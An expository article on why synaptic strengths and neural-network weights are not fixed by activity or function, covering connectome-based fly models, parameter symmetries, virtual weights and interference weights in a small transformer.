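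The researchers trained 50 such models by gradient descent to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings from neurons, and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. For 32 cell types, biologists already knew whether the cell responds more to light getting brighter or darker. The median prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly identified two families of cells, T4 and T5, as motion detectors.

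To find the source of this success, the researchers removed one ingredient at a time. With the real wiring but random strengths, the models still predicted the preference for brighter or darker light, but predicted poorly which cells detect motion. When the researchers supplied the connections but let training set the synapse counts, the models could predict that T4 and T5 cells respond to the direction of motion, but not which direction each one prefers. The counts therefore carried information about function, but only some of the predictions needed it.

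The task did not determine the circuit, either. One subtype, T4c, responds to upward motion in real flies. It responded to upward motion in some of the 50 models and to downward motion in others, and in a third group it had no preferred direction. The average task errors of the three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The upward group, which matches real flies, had the lowest error, but it was less than 0.4% below the downward group's.

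Sparse wiring probably helped. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to predict the activity of their units from the wiring and the task alone. The typical correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80% did. Adding rough estimates of the connection strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density, so strengths are worth measuring even roughly.

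### Why activity does not fix the weights

A simulation of the mouse's visual cortex shows the problem on a larger scale. Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, built ten networks, each with about 67,000 neurons of 19 types and 24 million connections. With the wiring fixed, training adjusted the weights until the networks matched recordings from mice, including how fast each type of neuron fires and how strongly it prefers edges of a particular orientation. A penalty kept the spread of weights between each pair of cell types close to what physiologists had measured in connected neurons.

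The researchers then trained ten networks without the penalty. Their activity matched the recordings about as well as before. Higher scores mean a closer match, and the median score for firing rates was 0.70 with the penalty and 0.73 without it. For orientation preference, the scores were 0.64 and 0.68.

However, the weights were organised differently. In the networks with the penalty, excitatory neurons in layers 2 and 3 connected more strongly to neurons that preferred the same direction of motion. Without the penalty, connections were stronger between neurons that preferred different orientations. Across the whole network, the penalty led to strong excitation between neurons with similar responses and strong inhibition between neurons with opposite ones, whereas without it both kinds of pair acquired strong weights.

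No one could tell from activity alone which of these wiring rules the mouse uses. Suppose a neuron receives input from one excitatory and one inhibitory cell, which always fire together. Each pair of spikes raises its voltage by 0.2 mV whether the weights are 0.2 mV and 0 or 0.5 mV and −0.3 mV. As long as the two cells keep firing together, no recording of spikes can distinguish the two cases, but a claim such as "inhibition is strong between cells that respond alike" is true only in the second. If the inhibitory cell is silenced, each excitatory spike still raises the voltage by 0.2 mV in the first case, but raises it by 0.5 mV in the second.

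Ito and colleagues matched statistics for whole cell types rather than the activity of every neuron, which leaves even more freedom. More detailed recordings would rule out some of the alternatives but, as the example shows, not necessarily all of them. Trained artificial networks have a similar freedom.

Behavior is a still weaker constraint, especially when a trainable component stands between the brain model and the body. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body. They sent signals from the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons and trained a separate artificial network, by trial and reward, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's six legs. The virtual animal walked realistically, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues call the result "biologically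 meaningless" and intend it as a warning. Since a worm's connectome can produce a fly's walk in this way, a realistic walk from a fly's connectome is little evidence that its weights are correct.

After the release of the male fly's connectome in 2026, people posted videos of virtual fly brains playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, running Doom and controlling a robot. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose source code he could find and concluded that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said that it was overtrained on one track, failed on others and made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome or changed its weights by gradient descent, and Mineault writes that the connectome is "beside the point" in those cases.

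Shiu and colleagues' predictions are better evidence because they tuned one constant on one response, then tested the model on neurons and tastes not used in the tuning. Their shuffled control also showed that the model did not work with just any set of weights. A demonstration with a trained controller would need a similar control, in which a new controller is trained for a scrambled connectome.

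### Measuring effects and predicting strengths from images

Pospisil and colleagues propose to measure the weights in living flies, with the connectome as a first guess. They call the resulting table of causal effects the *effectome*. The difficulty with ordinary recordings is that two neurons may rise and fall together because one drives the other or because a third drives both. A laser that stimulates the first neuron at random times can separate these cases, since no neuron in the brain influences the laser. If the laser acts on the second neuron only through the first, then:

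effect of X on Y = change in Y per laser pulse ÷ change in X per laser pulse

If a pulse adds 10 spikes to X and 2 to Y, the effect is 0.2, regardless of any input the two neurons share.

The fly brain has more than ten billion pairs of neurons, far too many to estimate each pair's effect in this way from noisy data. But only about 0.01% of the pairs have contacts. Pospisil and colleagues therefore start with a *prior*, a range of plausible values for each effect before it is measured. The centre of the range is proportional to the signed synapse count. The variance of the prior is the absolute value of the centre plus a small constant, so the range is narrow for unconnected pairs and wide for connected ones.

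As an invented example, suppose the small constant is 0.01 and a measurement gives an effect of 2 with a noise variance of 1. For an unconnected pair, the prior is centred on 0 with a variance of 0.01, and the combined estimate is 0.02, so the method treats the measurement as noise. For a pair whose synapse count implies an effect of 4, the prior variance is 4.01, and the combined estimate is 2.4, much closer to the measured effect than to the one implied by the count. More data can outweigh the prior even for the unconnected pair, whose estimate rises to 1.8 if the noise variance falls to 0.001.

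The researchers tested the method in simulations of 121,327 neurons. With the most data, the estimates that used the connectome explained most of the variation in the true effects, while those without it were still worse than guessing the average. But the simulation's true effects were a distorted copy of the connectome, so the first guess was roughly right by design. The worm recordings suggest that it could be much further off in a real animal. Pospisil and colleagues accept that real effects may be only weakly related to the connectome and will probably change with the state of the nervous system. They also doubt that anyone can stimulate every neuron independently, and use the connectome to rank small circuits that experimenters could measure first.

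Another proposal is to improve the images. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a program to predict a synapse's physiology from its fine structure and molecules. The paper calls this program an *ultrastructure-to-dynamics compiler*, after the programs that translate code into instructions a computer can run. Besides the wiring and the shapes of the cells, the images would show receptors and other proteins, and how closely they line up across the synaptic gap. Expansion microscopy, which enlarges tissue before imaging it, can already provide some of this. For each synapse, the program would output a range of likely values for conductance, time course, plasticity and randomness, instead of one number. These would still be summaries, and Kording and colleagues would judge them by their predictions, not by whether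 each one corresponds to a particular molecule.

To train the program, researchers have to measure how a piece of tissue responds and then image the molecules in the same piece. They also have to measure how the response changes when a drug, a genetic change or a pulse of light alters the synapse, because ordinary activity is consistent with too many explanations. Kording and colleagues think that useful predictions would need such paired data for hundreds of classes of synapse, each under several conditions. No standardised collection of this kind exists. Some large datasets combine images with recordings of activity, but most lack the molecular labels, the measurements of synaptic currents or the interventions. A program trained on enough examples might then work on tissue that nobody has recorded from, which would be useful because imaging is becoming cheaper much faster than recording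 is improving.

Kording and colleagues see this as an advance on the approach of Lappalainen and colleagues, in which the strengths depend on the task the modeller assumes and may need refitting if that task changes. But a compiler would have to deal with similar-looking synapses that can behave differently. And because an image of fixed tissue cannot show which neuromodulators were active at a given moment, the compiler would have to give different predictions for different neuromodulatory states.

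They want to score it on cases outside its training data, for example by having it predict the size and variability of a synapse's responses under a drug absent from that data. They suggest testing it first on the retina, because the retina's inputs, outputs and cell types are well known, and say that the program fails if the method does not work even there. Researchers could also use the worm to check whether molecular labels improve on predictions from the wiring alone.

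## Why a trained weight's value is not fixed by what the network does

Recordings of a brain's activity do not determine its synaptic strengths, partly because the recordings are incomplete. For an artificial network, even a record of its output on every possible input can be insufficient to determine the weights.

Unlike synaptic strength, a trained weight is one exactly stored number, with no release or receptor process beneath it. Even so, a network could often do the same thing with a very different number in its place. A *parameter symmetry* is a change to the parameters that leaves every output the same. Parameters are *identifiable* if the network's outputs determine them, apart from a short list of well-understood symmetries.

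### Rescaling and reordering units

Take a unit with rectification, usually called a ReLU unit, that has an input weight of 2, a constant of 1 and an output weight of 3. Its contribution to the next layer is:

3 × max(0, 2x + 1)

Multiplying a number by a positive factor before rectification has the same effect as multiplying by it afterwards. One can therefore triple everything inside the brackets and divide the output weight by three:

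3 × max(0, 2x + 1) = 1 × max(0, 6x + 3)

When x is 1, both sides equal 9, and when x is −1, both are zero. An input weight of 2 with an output weight of 3 computes the same function as 6 with 1, or 0.02 with 300, as long as the constant is scaled by the same factor as the input weight. If the unit has many connections, all its input weights are multiplied by that factor and all its output weights are divided by it. A large weight therefore does not necessarily mean a strong connection.

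Each ReLU unit has one free scaling factor. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that this rescaling does not preserve the network's output with sigmoid or tanh, two S-shaped activation functions, but that reordering units preserves it with any activation function. If two units in a layer are swapped along with all their weights, the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, so "the weight from unit 4 to unit 7" need not refer to the same thing in two networks that compute the same function.

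Rescaling leaves some quantities unchanged. The factor is positive, so every weight keeps its sign. The ratios between a unit's input weights stay the same, and so does the input at which the unit switches on (x = −0.5 in the example). *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) proves that the product of the weights along any path from the network's input to its output also stays the same. Rescaling a unit on the path multiplies the weight before it by some factor and divides the weight after it by the same factor, so the factors cancel, and the product in the example is always 6.

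### Normalisation and attention

Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from this list and adds its results back to it.

Before a layer reads the list, most transformers normalise it, which means dividing the numbers by their spread and multiplying each by a learned gain. A gain of 0.5 followed by a weight of 4 has the same effect as a gain of 1 followed by a weight of 2. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, therefore fold the gains into the weights that follow. They cannot fold in the division by the spread, which depends on the input.

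Attention allows much more freedom. An attention head moves information from one token to another, using four matrices. To decide how much token x should take from token y, it multiplies x by the query matrix Q and y by the key matrix K, and compares the results:

score = (xQ) · (yK) = x (QKᵀ) yᵀ

The head converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The value matrix V and the output matrix O then determine what the head copies and where in the list it puts the copy. They too matter only through their product.

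The score contains Q and K only as the product QKᵀ. For any invertible matrix S, replacing Q with QS and K with K(S⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the scores unchanged, because S and its inverse cancel in the product. If Q and K are single numbers, for example, 2 and 3 give the same scores as 6 and 1, or as −2 and −3, so even the sign of a stored query weight is not fixed.

A typical head has 64 columns in each matrix, so S contains 4,096 freely chosen numbers. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, calculates that 1/(2H) of the parameters are redundant in a layer that divides its width among H heads, or half with one head and about 4% with twelve. Many models also use rotary encoding, which marks each token's position by rotating its query and key. S must then be compatible with the rotations, which leaves 64 free numbers for the queries and keys instead of 4,096.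 Rotary encoding does not restrict the value and output matrices, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses this freedom to rotate them into a form that still works when stored at lower precision.

Elhage and colleagues point out that one can also rotate the whole residual stream without changing what the network does, if one makes the matching change to every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. This could change the value of almost every weight.

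| Change | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Rescaling a ReLU unit | signs, ratios between its input weights, products along whole paths |
| Reordering units | each unit's own set of weights |
| Folding in a gain | gain × weight |
| Inserting S into a head | QKᵀ (or VOᵀ, for values and outputs) |
| Rotating the residual stream | the combined effect of writing to the stream and reading from it |

### Virtual weights and the sum over paths

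In a transformer, two units in different layers usually have no stored weight between them. Suppose unit A adds 3 times its activity to one entry of the residual stream, and a later unit C multiplies that entry by 0.4. A then contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 times its activity to C's input. The 1.2 is a *virtual weight*, the total linear effect of one interpretable unit on another along a path, found by multiplying the matrices between them. If A writes to several entries, the matrix product sums their contributions.

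Now suppose that an attention head between A and C reads the same entry and adds −0.9 times its value back to the stream. There are now two paths from A to C:

direct path: 3 × 0.4 = 1.2

path through the head: 3 × (−0.9) × 0.4 = −1.08

total effect: 1.2 − 1.08 = 0.12

The effect along each path is about ten times as large as the total effect. A researcher who looked only at the direct path would conclude that A strongly excites C, and one who looked only at the head would conclude that A strongly inhibits C.

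The sum comes from expanding a product. The stream after the head is (1 − 0.9) times what it was before, so the total is 3 × (1 − 0.9) × 0.4, and multiplying out the brackets gives one term per path. Elhage and colleagues apply this expansion to whole transformers. Two layers that multiply the stream by (1 + a) and (1 + b) give 1 + a + b + ab, which has four terms and so four paths. Ten such layers give 1,024 paths.

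The total also depends on the text. The figure of −0.9 holds only if the head gives the current token its full attention. If the token gets only half, the second path contributes −0.54 and the total rises to 0.66. A ReLU unit on a path would block that path completely on some inputs. So the paths may cancel on one input and not on another, even though each path's virtual weight is fixed.

Turner, Wu and Batson found nearly complete cancellation in a trained network (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). One of its features was active mainly at line breaks in computer code, and it depended on the current token and on whether the earlier text looked like code. The largest positive virtual weights on the direct path to this feature, however, came from the token's position in the text, which suggested that the feature tracked position.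 But position also reached the feature through attention, and this contribution nearly cancelled the direct one. Plotted against each other, the two contributions lay close to a line with a slope of −0.993, so their sum was roughly constant.

Rotating the residual stream does not change virtual weights, so they are better candidates for explanation than the stored numbers. But if A is a ReLU unit, rescaling it changes the 3 and therefore the virtual weight of 1.2. Virtual weights also cannot be set independently. The network that Turner and colleagues studied has 4,096 possible tokens, so the direct path from input token to predicted token contains 16.8 million virtual weights, but only about 2.1 million stored numbers determine them. No edit of the file removes just one virtual weight, and some virtual weights make the network's predictions worse.

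### The comparison with N, p and q

In both a synapse and a network, the value of a product does not determine its factors. Synapses A and B both have a strength of 0.2 mV but differ in N, p and q, just as a path product of 6 may come from 2 × 3 or 6 × 1. The same is true of sums. A total effect of 0.12 does not determine the effect of each path, just as the strength of a multapse does not determine the strength of each contact.

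However, a physiologist can tell A and B apart by measuring N, p and q separately, because the three factors affect more than the average response. The two settings of the ReLU unit give the same output on every input, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish them. Anyone can read the factors in the file, but how the product divides between them does not affect what the network computes.

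The individual values do matter when the weights change. If we ignore the constant in the ReLU example and suppose that the loss has a gradient of 1 with respect to the product of the two weights, the gradient for each weight equals the other weight. With a step size of 0.01, one step of gradient descent changes weights of 2 and 3 to 1.97 and 2.98, and their product falls from 6 to 5.87. The same step changes weights of 6 and 1 to 5.99 and 0.94, and their product falls from 6 to 5.63. Two networks that behave identically can therefore learn at different speeds, much as two synapses of equal strength can differ in how much further they can change.

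This is a problem for researchers who use gradient size to judge how important a part of the network is. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, multiplied the query matrices of some attention heads by a factor and divided the key matrices by the same factor. The predictions stayed the same, but the ranking of the heads by gradient changed. In the most extreme case, Kim removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, once using the ranking from before rescaling and once using the ranking from after. The two sets of removed heads differed by four heads. One pruned model was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, about the same as guessing. Removing a head and measuring the effect on the output avoids the problem, because rescaling does not change the result.

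### Does training choose a setting?

Training favours some equivalent settings over others, so most of these alternatives may never occur. Many training recipes include *weight decay*, which pulls every weight towards zero. In its simplest form, it adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. For two weights with a product of 6, that sum is 37 if the weights are 6 and 1, and 13 if they are 2 and 3. The lowest possible sum is 12, when both are about 2.45. Weight decay therefore pushes the two weights towards equal size.

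The final weights also depend on their starting values. In the gradient step above, the difference between the squares of the two weights was 2² − 3² = −5 before the step and −4.9995 after it. With infinitely small steps and no weight decay, this difference would never change. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, list all the conserved quantities of this kind for an attention layer, such as the entries of QᵀQ − KᵀK. Real training uses finite steps, and in the language model they trained, these quantities were only approximately conserved, less so for some matrices as training went on. Morrow adds that optimisers with momentum, which carry over part of earlier steps, can move the weights in directions that do not affect the output at all.

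The reply is largely right about scale. Kim examined eight publicly released models and found that factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance their paired matrices. Kim found nothing like 0.02 and 300. But then a weight of 2.45 reflects the training recipe as well as the function the network computes, and a different recipe could have given 2 or 3.

Balance also leaves much of the freedom in attention. The conserved quantities account for 2,080 of the 4,096 free numbers in S. The other 2,016 describe rotations, which do not change the sum of squares, so weight decay does not determine them. It does not determine the order of the units in a layer either. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes designs that remove the freedom to reorder units, for instance by leaving out some connections so that the units are no longer interchangeable.

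Retraining a network from a different random start shows which of its weights are reproducible. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) applies this test to small networks that compress many features into a short list of numbers and then recover the features. In fully trained networks, the virtual weights that the task required agreed between runs, but those that arose only from the compression did not. The stored weights need not match between runs, because rotating the short list changes them without affecting any virtual weight.

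### What the function does determine

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that rescaling and reordering are the only symmetries in part of the parameter space of almost every ReLU architecture. Weights there are fairly informative, because one can balance every unit, match the units of two networks and compare the rest directly. The number of independent ways to change the function in this region equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 parameters but only ten independent ways to change its function. When each hidden unit has a thousand inputs, subtracting one parameter per unit makes little difference.

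Other networks have more redundancy, even when they need every unit, because a later layer can hide a change in an earlier one. Suppose one unit computes h = max(0, x) and the next computes max(0, h − 1). The result is zero until x reaches 1 and then rises. If the first unit instead computes max(0, x − 0.5) and the second subtracts 0.5, the result is the same. The first unit now switches on at 0.5 rather than 0, which no rescaling could achieve, but the second unit outputs zero at both points. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) describe all the symmetries of this kind for one class of networks and give an efficient test of whether two sets of parameters compute the same function. They also construct networks in which every pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable but the whole network is not, so checking one layer at a time is not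 enough.

For single attention layers, Nguyen and Montúfar prove that changes like S are the only small changes that leave the function the same, provided that the matrices have full rank and no two heads share the same QKᵀ. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves a similar result for rotary encoding, also under conditions on the matrices. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, studies stacks of single-head layers without ReLU units. The function of such a stack almost always determines each layer's score matrix, expressed in terms of the original input, and the product of all the value matrices. It does not determine the separate factors. In exceptional cases it determines less. For example, if one layer makes all tokens identical, the function does not determine the scores of any later layer.

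Even where the function determines these products, recovering them may be impractical. Konda considers an experimenter who knows only the derivatives of the network's output at an input of zero. For a one-layer network, the experimenter needs derivatives up to the third order. In a four-layer network, the last layer's score matrix does not affect any derivative below the 55th order.

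## One weight shared by many computations

A network usually has far more virtual weights than stored numbers, so training cannot set each virtual weight separately, and some end up with values that no part of the task requires. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed small networks representing more features than they had units. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) extended the idea to *weight superposition*, arguing that if features share units, the connections between them must share weights.

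### How shared units lead to shared weights

Suppose again that three features share two units, with A as (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87). A second layer also has two units, which represent the features A′, B′ and C′ with the same three vectors. The task is to copy each feature, so that A activates only A′, B only B′ and C only C′. With one unit per feature, this would take nine weights, three of 1 and six of 0, but here four weights have to produce all nine connections between features.

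The 2023 note constructs the stored weights by adding up a contribution from each ideal connection. The contribution of A → A′ to the weight between two units is:

ideal weight × A's value at the sending unit × A′'s value at the receiving unit

For the three connections this gives:

| Stored weight | A → A′ | B → B′ | C → C′ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit to first unit | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
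| First unit to second unit | 0 | −0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Second unit to first unit | 0 | −0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Second unit to second unit | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

All three connections use the first weight. The zero weights are shared too, because B → B′ and C → C′ contribute opposite amounts, which cancel.

To find the virtual weights, send A through alone. It sets the second layer to (1.5, 0), which is 1.5 in the direction of A′ and −0.75 in the directions of B′ and C′. Reducing every stored weight by a third brings the useful connections down to 1:

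| | A′ | B′ | C′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The task doesn't require any of the six negative weights, but no choice of stored weights can remove them all. The arrows for A, B and C add up to (0, 0), so the virtual weights from A, B and C to any later feature must also add up to zero. If B → B′ is 1, the other two weights into B′ must add up to −1. Changing A → B′ to 0 would therefore make C → B′ −1. Different arrows would not solve the problem, because any three arrows in a plane satisfy some relation of this kind.

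Olah and colleagues doubt that the contributions to a weight always add up to its value, so the first table may not show how each stored weight divides into shares. In their example, a network must double two features that share a unit, one represented by positive values and the other by negative values. A single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas adding the two contributions would give 4. They suspect that a shared weight is sometimes closer to the largest contribution than to the sum. In that case, nobody can say how much of the 2 belongs to each feature.

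### Two definitions of interference

Olah, Turner and Conerly's toy-model note gives two definitions of an interference weight. The first splits every virtual weight into two parts:

observed weight = ideal weight + interference

The ideal weight is roughly the value a virtual weight would have after training if every virtual weight could be set independently. In the example above, A → B′ has an ideal weight of 0 and an interference of −0.5.

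The second definition uses the loss:

ΔL = loss without the weight − loss with the weight

A weight is real if removing it clearly increases the loss, and interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. Removing A → B′ changes nothing when A occurs alone, because rectification already turns the −0.5 at B′ into zero. When A and B occur together, removing it raises B′ from 0.5 to its correct value of 1. This weight is therefore interference by both definitions.

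The definitions can conflict when features tend to occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a network can arrange such features so that the overlap between them strengthens the signal. Suppose a network detects one feature partly through a weight of 0.4 from another feature that usually occurs with it. With more units, the network would not need this weight, so its ideal value is 0 and the first definition counts all of it as interference. But removing it from the trained network would weaken a correct signal and raise the loss, so it is real by the second definition.

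In the simplest toy networks, which only copy features, the real weights stand out by their size. Olah and colleagues tested a harder case by training a network to imitate a sparse set of connections between 128 inputs and 128 outputs through a channel of 16 units. Only about 205 of the 16,384 virtual weights correspond to a connection in the original. The real weights and the interference overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same overlap for a feature in a language model.

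Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, reproduced the toy network, but only by fixing the weights into the channel and training the weights out of it. They object that removing one weight at a time ignores how weights act together. For example, if two weights cancel, removing either one may raise the loss, although removing both would change nothing. They trained a method to rank the weights by removing many at once. Removing the lowest-ranked weights lowered the network's loss, so the interference had been making the network worse.

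### Interference in a small language model

Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on real text, 98 million tokens of English and computer code. The model has four attention heads, a residual stream of 256 numbers and about 2.9 million parameters. Its layer also contains a block of 1,024 ReLU units, many of which respond to several unrelated things. They replaced this block with a *transcoder*, a separate network they trained to reproduce the block's output using 4,096 features, few of them active at once. They then added the transcoder's error back in so that the rewritten network gave the same outputs as the original.

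They then wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and predictions. Each current or earlier input can be one of 4,096 tokens or 1,024 positions, and each head has its own weights:

| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to prediction | 21 |
| Current token or position to feature | 21 |
| Feature to prediction | 17 |
| Earlier token or position to prediction, through a head | 84 |
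| Earlier token or position to feature, through a head | 84 |
| Pairs of tokens or positions, which set the attention scores | 105 |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters. These weights describe the same computation as the original file, but each connects two things that a person might be able to interpret.

The network gives every candidate for the next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Its loss, measured in *nats*, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next.

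The *effectiveness* of a weight is an estimate of how much the probabilities would change without it:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var(a)

Here a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the scores, and Var is the variance of that list, with each token weighted by its predicted probability. If a weight w affects the score of only one token, the formula becomes:

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

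The activity of the source is s, and p is the predicted probability of the target token. When s = 1, a weight of 4 to a token with p = 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.0008, while a weight of 1 to a token with p = 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, about 130 times as much.

*Helpfulness* is the average of ΔL over the data, so it is positive if the weight improves the predictions. When a weight affects only one token's score, removing it changes the loss by:

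log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw

The final sw term applies only when the target token comes next. With s = 1, w = 1 and p = 0.3, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.21 if another token follows and raises it by 0.79 if the target follows. The weight therefore lowers the average loss if the target follows in more than 21% of such cases.

### A large weight that is never right

One text in the training data contains the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" in capitals. After the token "IN", the network correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to a prediction raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The final sw in the helpfulness formula is therefore always absent, and the logarithm is negative for any positive weight, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect.

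The weight can stay large because other contributions keep the probability of "utions" very low. When a token does not come next, the gradient of the loss with respect to its score equals its predicted probability, so at a probability of 0.0001, training barely lowers the score further. Changing the stored numbers behind the weight would also disturb many other connections, since every token passes through the same 256 numbers. Turner and colleagues see no reason why the weight would be large if training could set virtual weights directly.

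Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted the weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top tokens were also plausible endings in capitals.

Sorting by effectiveness also helped explain the feature for line breaks in computer code. This feature's position inputs through the direct path and through attention nearly cancel, together contributing at most about 30% of what it needs to become active. The most effective weights include strong negative ones from tokens for other kinds of blank space, which a search for only large positive weights would have missed. When the earlier text looks like code, attention sends similar signals to these tokens and to line breaks. The negative weights raise the amount of attention input the feature needs at the other blank tokens, so it is active mainly at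 line breaks.

Effectiveness and helpfulness both assess one weight at a time, however, so two paths that nearly cancel can each appear very influential.

### How many of the weights matter

Across the network, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. For one feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights raise the scores of tokens in Arabic script and are harmful or have little effect. Effectiveness predicts whether a weight is helpful better than size does, though imperfectly. In a sample of 1,111 weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed at moderate effectiveness, and all were helpful only at the highest effectiveness. In each of the six families of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

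The researchers then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, which typically lowers the probability of the correct token by about 1% of its value. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats. When only 1% remained, about as many weights as the original network has parameters, the predictions were much worse. Removing the smallest weights first, rather than the least effective, raised the loss much more.

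Most of the virtual weights are therefore dispensable, but those that remain are still too many to read. Turner and colleagues estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights over a billion tokens. The average was positive for 47.6% of the weights and negative for about 40%, and the rest had no effect. The 47.6% figure means little by itself, because an estimate for a weight with almost no effect is nearly as likely to be positive as negative. But tens of percent of the weights were helpful beyond statistical doubt, which amounts to tens of millions in the whole network.

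Helpfulness is very unevenly distributed, however. In the sample, the helpful weights together improved the loss about 13 times as much as the harmful ones worsened it. The researchers estimate that 2.43% of all the weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% would account for 99%. The 2.43% is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original. These totals assume that the weights' separate effects can be added, which may not hold when many weights are removed together.

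A large virtual weight is evidence that the source may affect the target, but not that the connection is important. The effect also depends on how often the source is active, whether the target is a plausible prediction at those times, and what the other paths contribute. A claim that the connection is useful also has to be checked against the loss.

Turner and colleagues point out that raw weights are still sometimes informative. For example, the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text lead to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights lower the scores of tokens such as "European". Sorting these weights by effectiveness hardly changes the list.

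They also suspect that the large number of helpful weights reflects the chosen units, and that the same network might look sparser in another *basis*, a different set of units for describing it. Suppose, for example, that each of 1,000 word-ending tokens makes each of 1,000 word-starting tokens more likely. Listing every pair takes a million weights, all of them helpful. With an intermediate feature for "a word has just ended", 2,000 weights would be enough. This explanation is reasonable and consistent with their results, but they have not found such a basis.

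### What is known about larger networks

The small network was easier to analyse than larger ones. It has no normalisation, so its virtual weights are fixed products of matrices, and it has only one layer, so there are few paths to follow. It was still improving when training stopped, and some of the transcoder's features respond to several unrelated things. The example of "IN" and "utions" avoids this last problem because it involves only tokens. Measuring helpfulness for every weight took too much computation even in this small network, and Turner and colleagues do not expect either measure to scale well to the largest models.

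Whether a weight is helpful also depends on the data. A weight that is useless on ordinary text could still matter on unusual inputs. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. They think researchers can probably ignore interference when studying what a model has learned to do, but say this view needs serious scrutiny.

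In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 features from an 18-layer language model and computed all their virtual weights to other features. They then checked about 150 million tokens to see which pairs were ever active together. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. These weights had no effect on how the model processed the sampled text, though the researchers caution that a larger sample might have included cases where they did.

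To filter out such weights, they multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active its source is when its target is active:

adjusted weight = virtual weight × average of (source × target) ÷ average of target

The adjustment changes a weight of 5 to 0 if the two features are never active together, and a weight of 0.5 to 1 if the source has an average activity of 2 when the target is active. It put many more understandable connections at the top of the list for a feature that prepares the model to name a game. However, some tiny virtual weights received high adjusted values, so the adjustment does more than remove interference. It also handles inhibition badly. A strong negative weight that always keeps its target silent is adjusted to 0, because the two features are never active together.

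Another solution is to study a narrow task. When Ameisen and colleagues considered only the 2,931 features prominent in two-digit addition, most of the connections made sense without adjustment.

Image models also show that size and joint activity are more useful together than separately. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, used a transcoder to find the features in three vision transformers. For each of 50 types of object, they selected the ten features with the strongest connections in that object's circuit and replaced each feature's activity with its average. They ranked the connections by virtual weight, by how often the two features were active together, or by the product of the two. The accuracy of the models was:

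| Model | Unchanged | Ten random features | Weight only | Joint activity only | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Features with large raw weights mattered more than random ones in all three models, but the product found more important features. The experiment removed whole features, so it does not show which of their individual weights were responsible.

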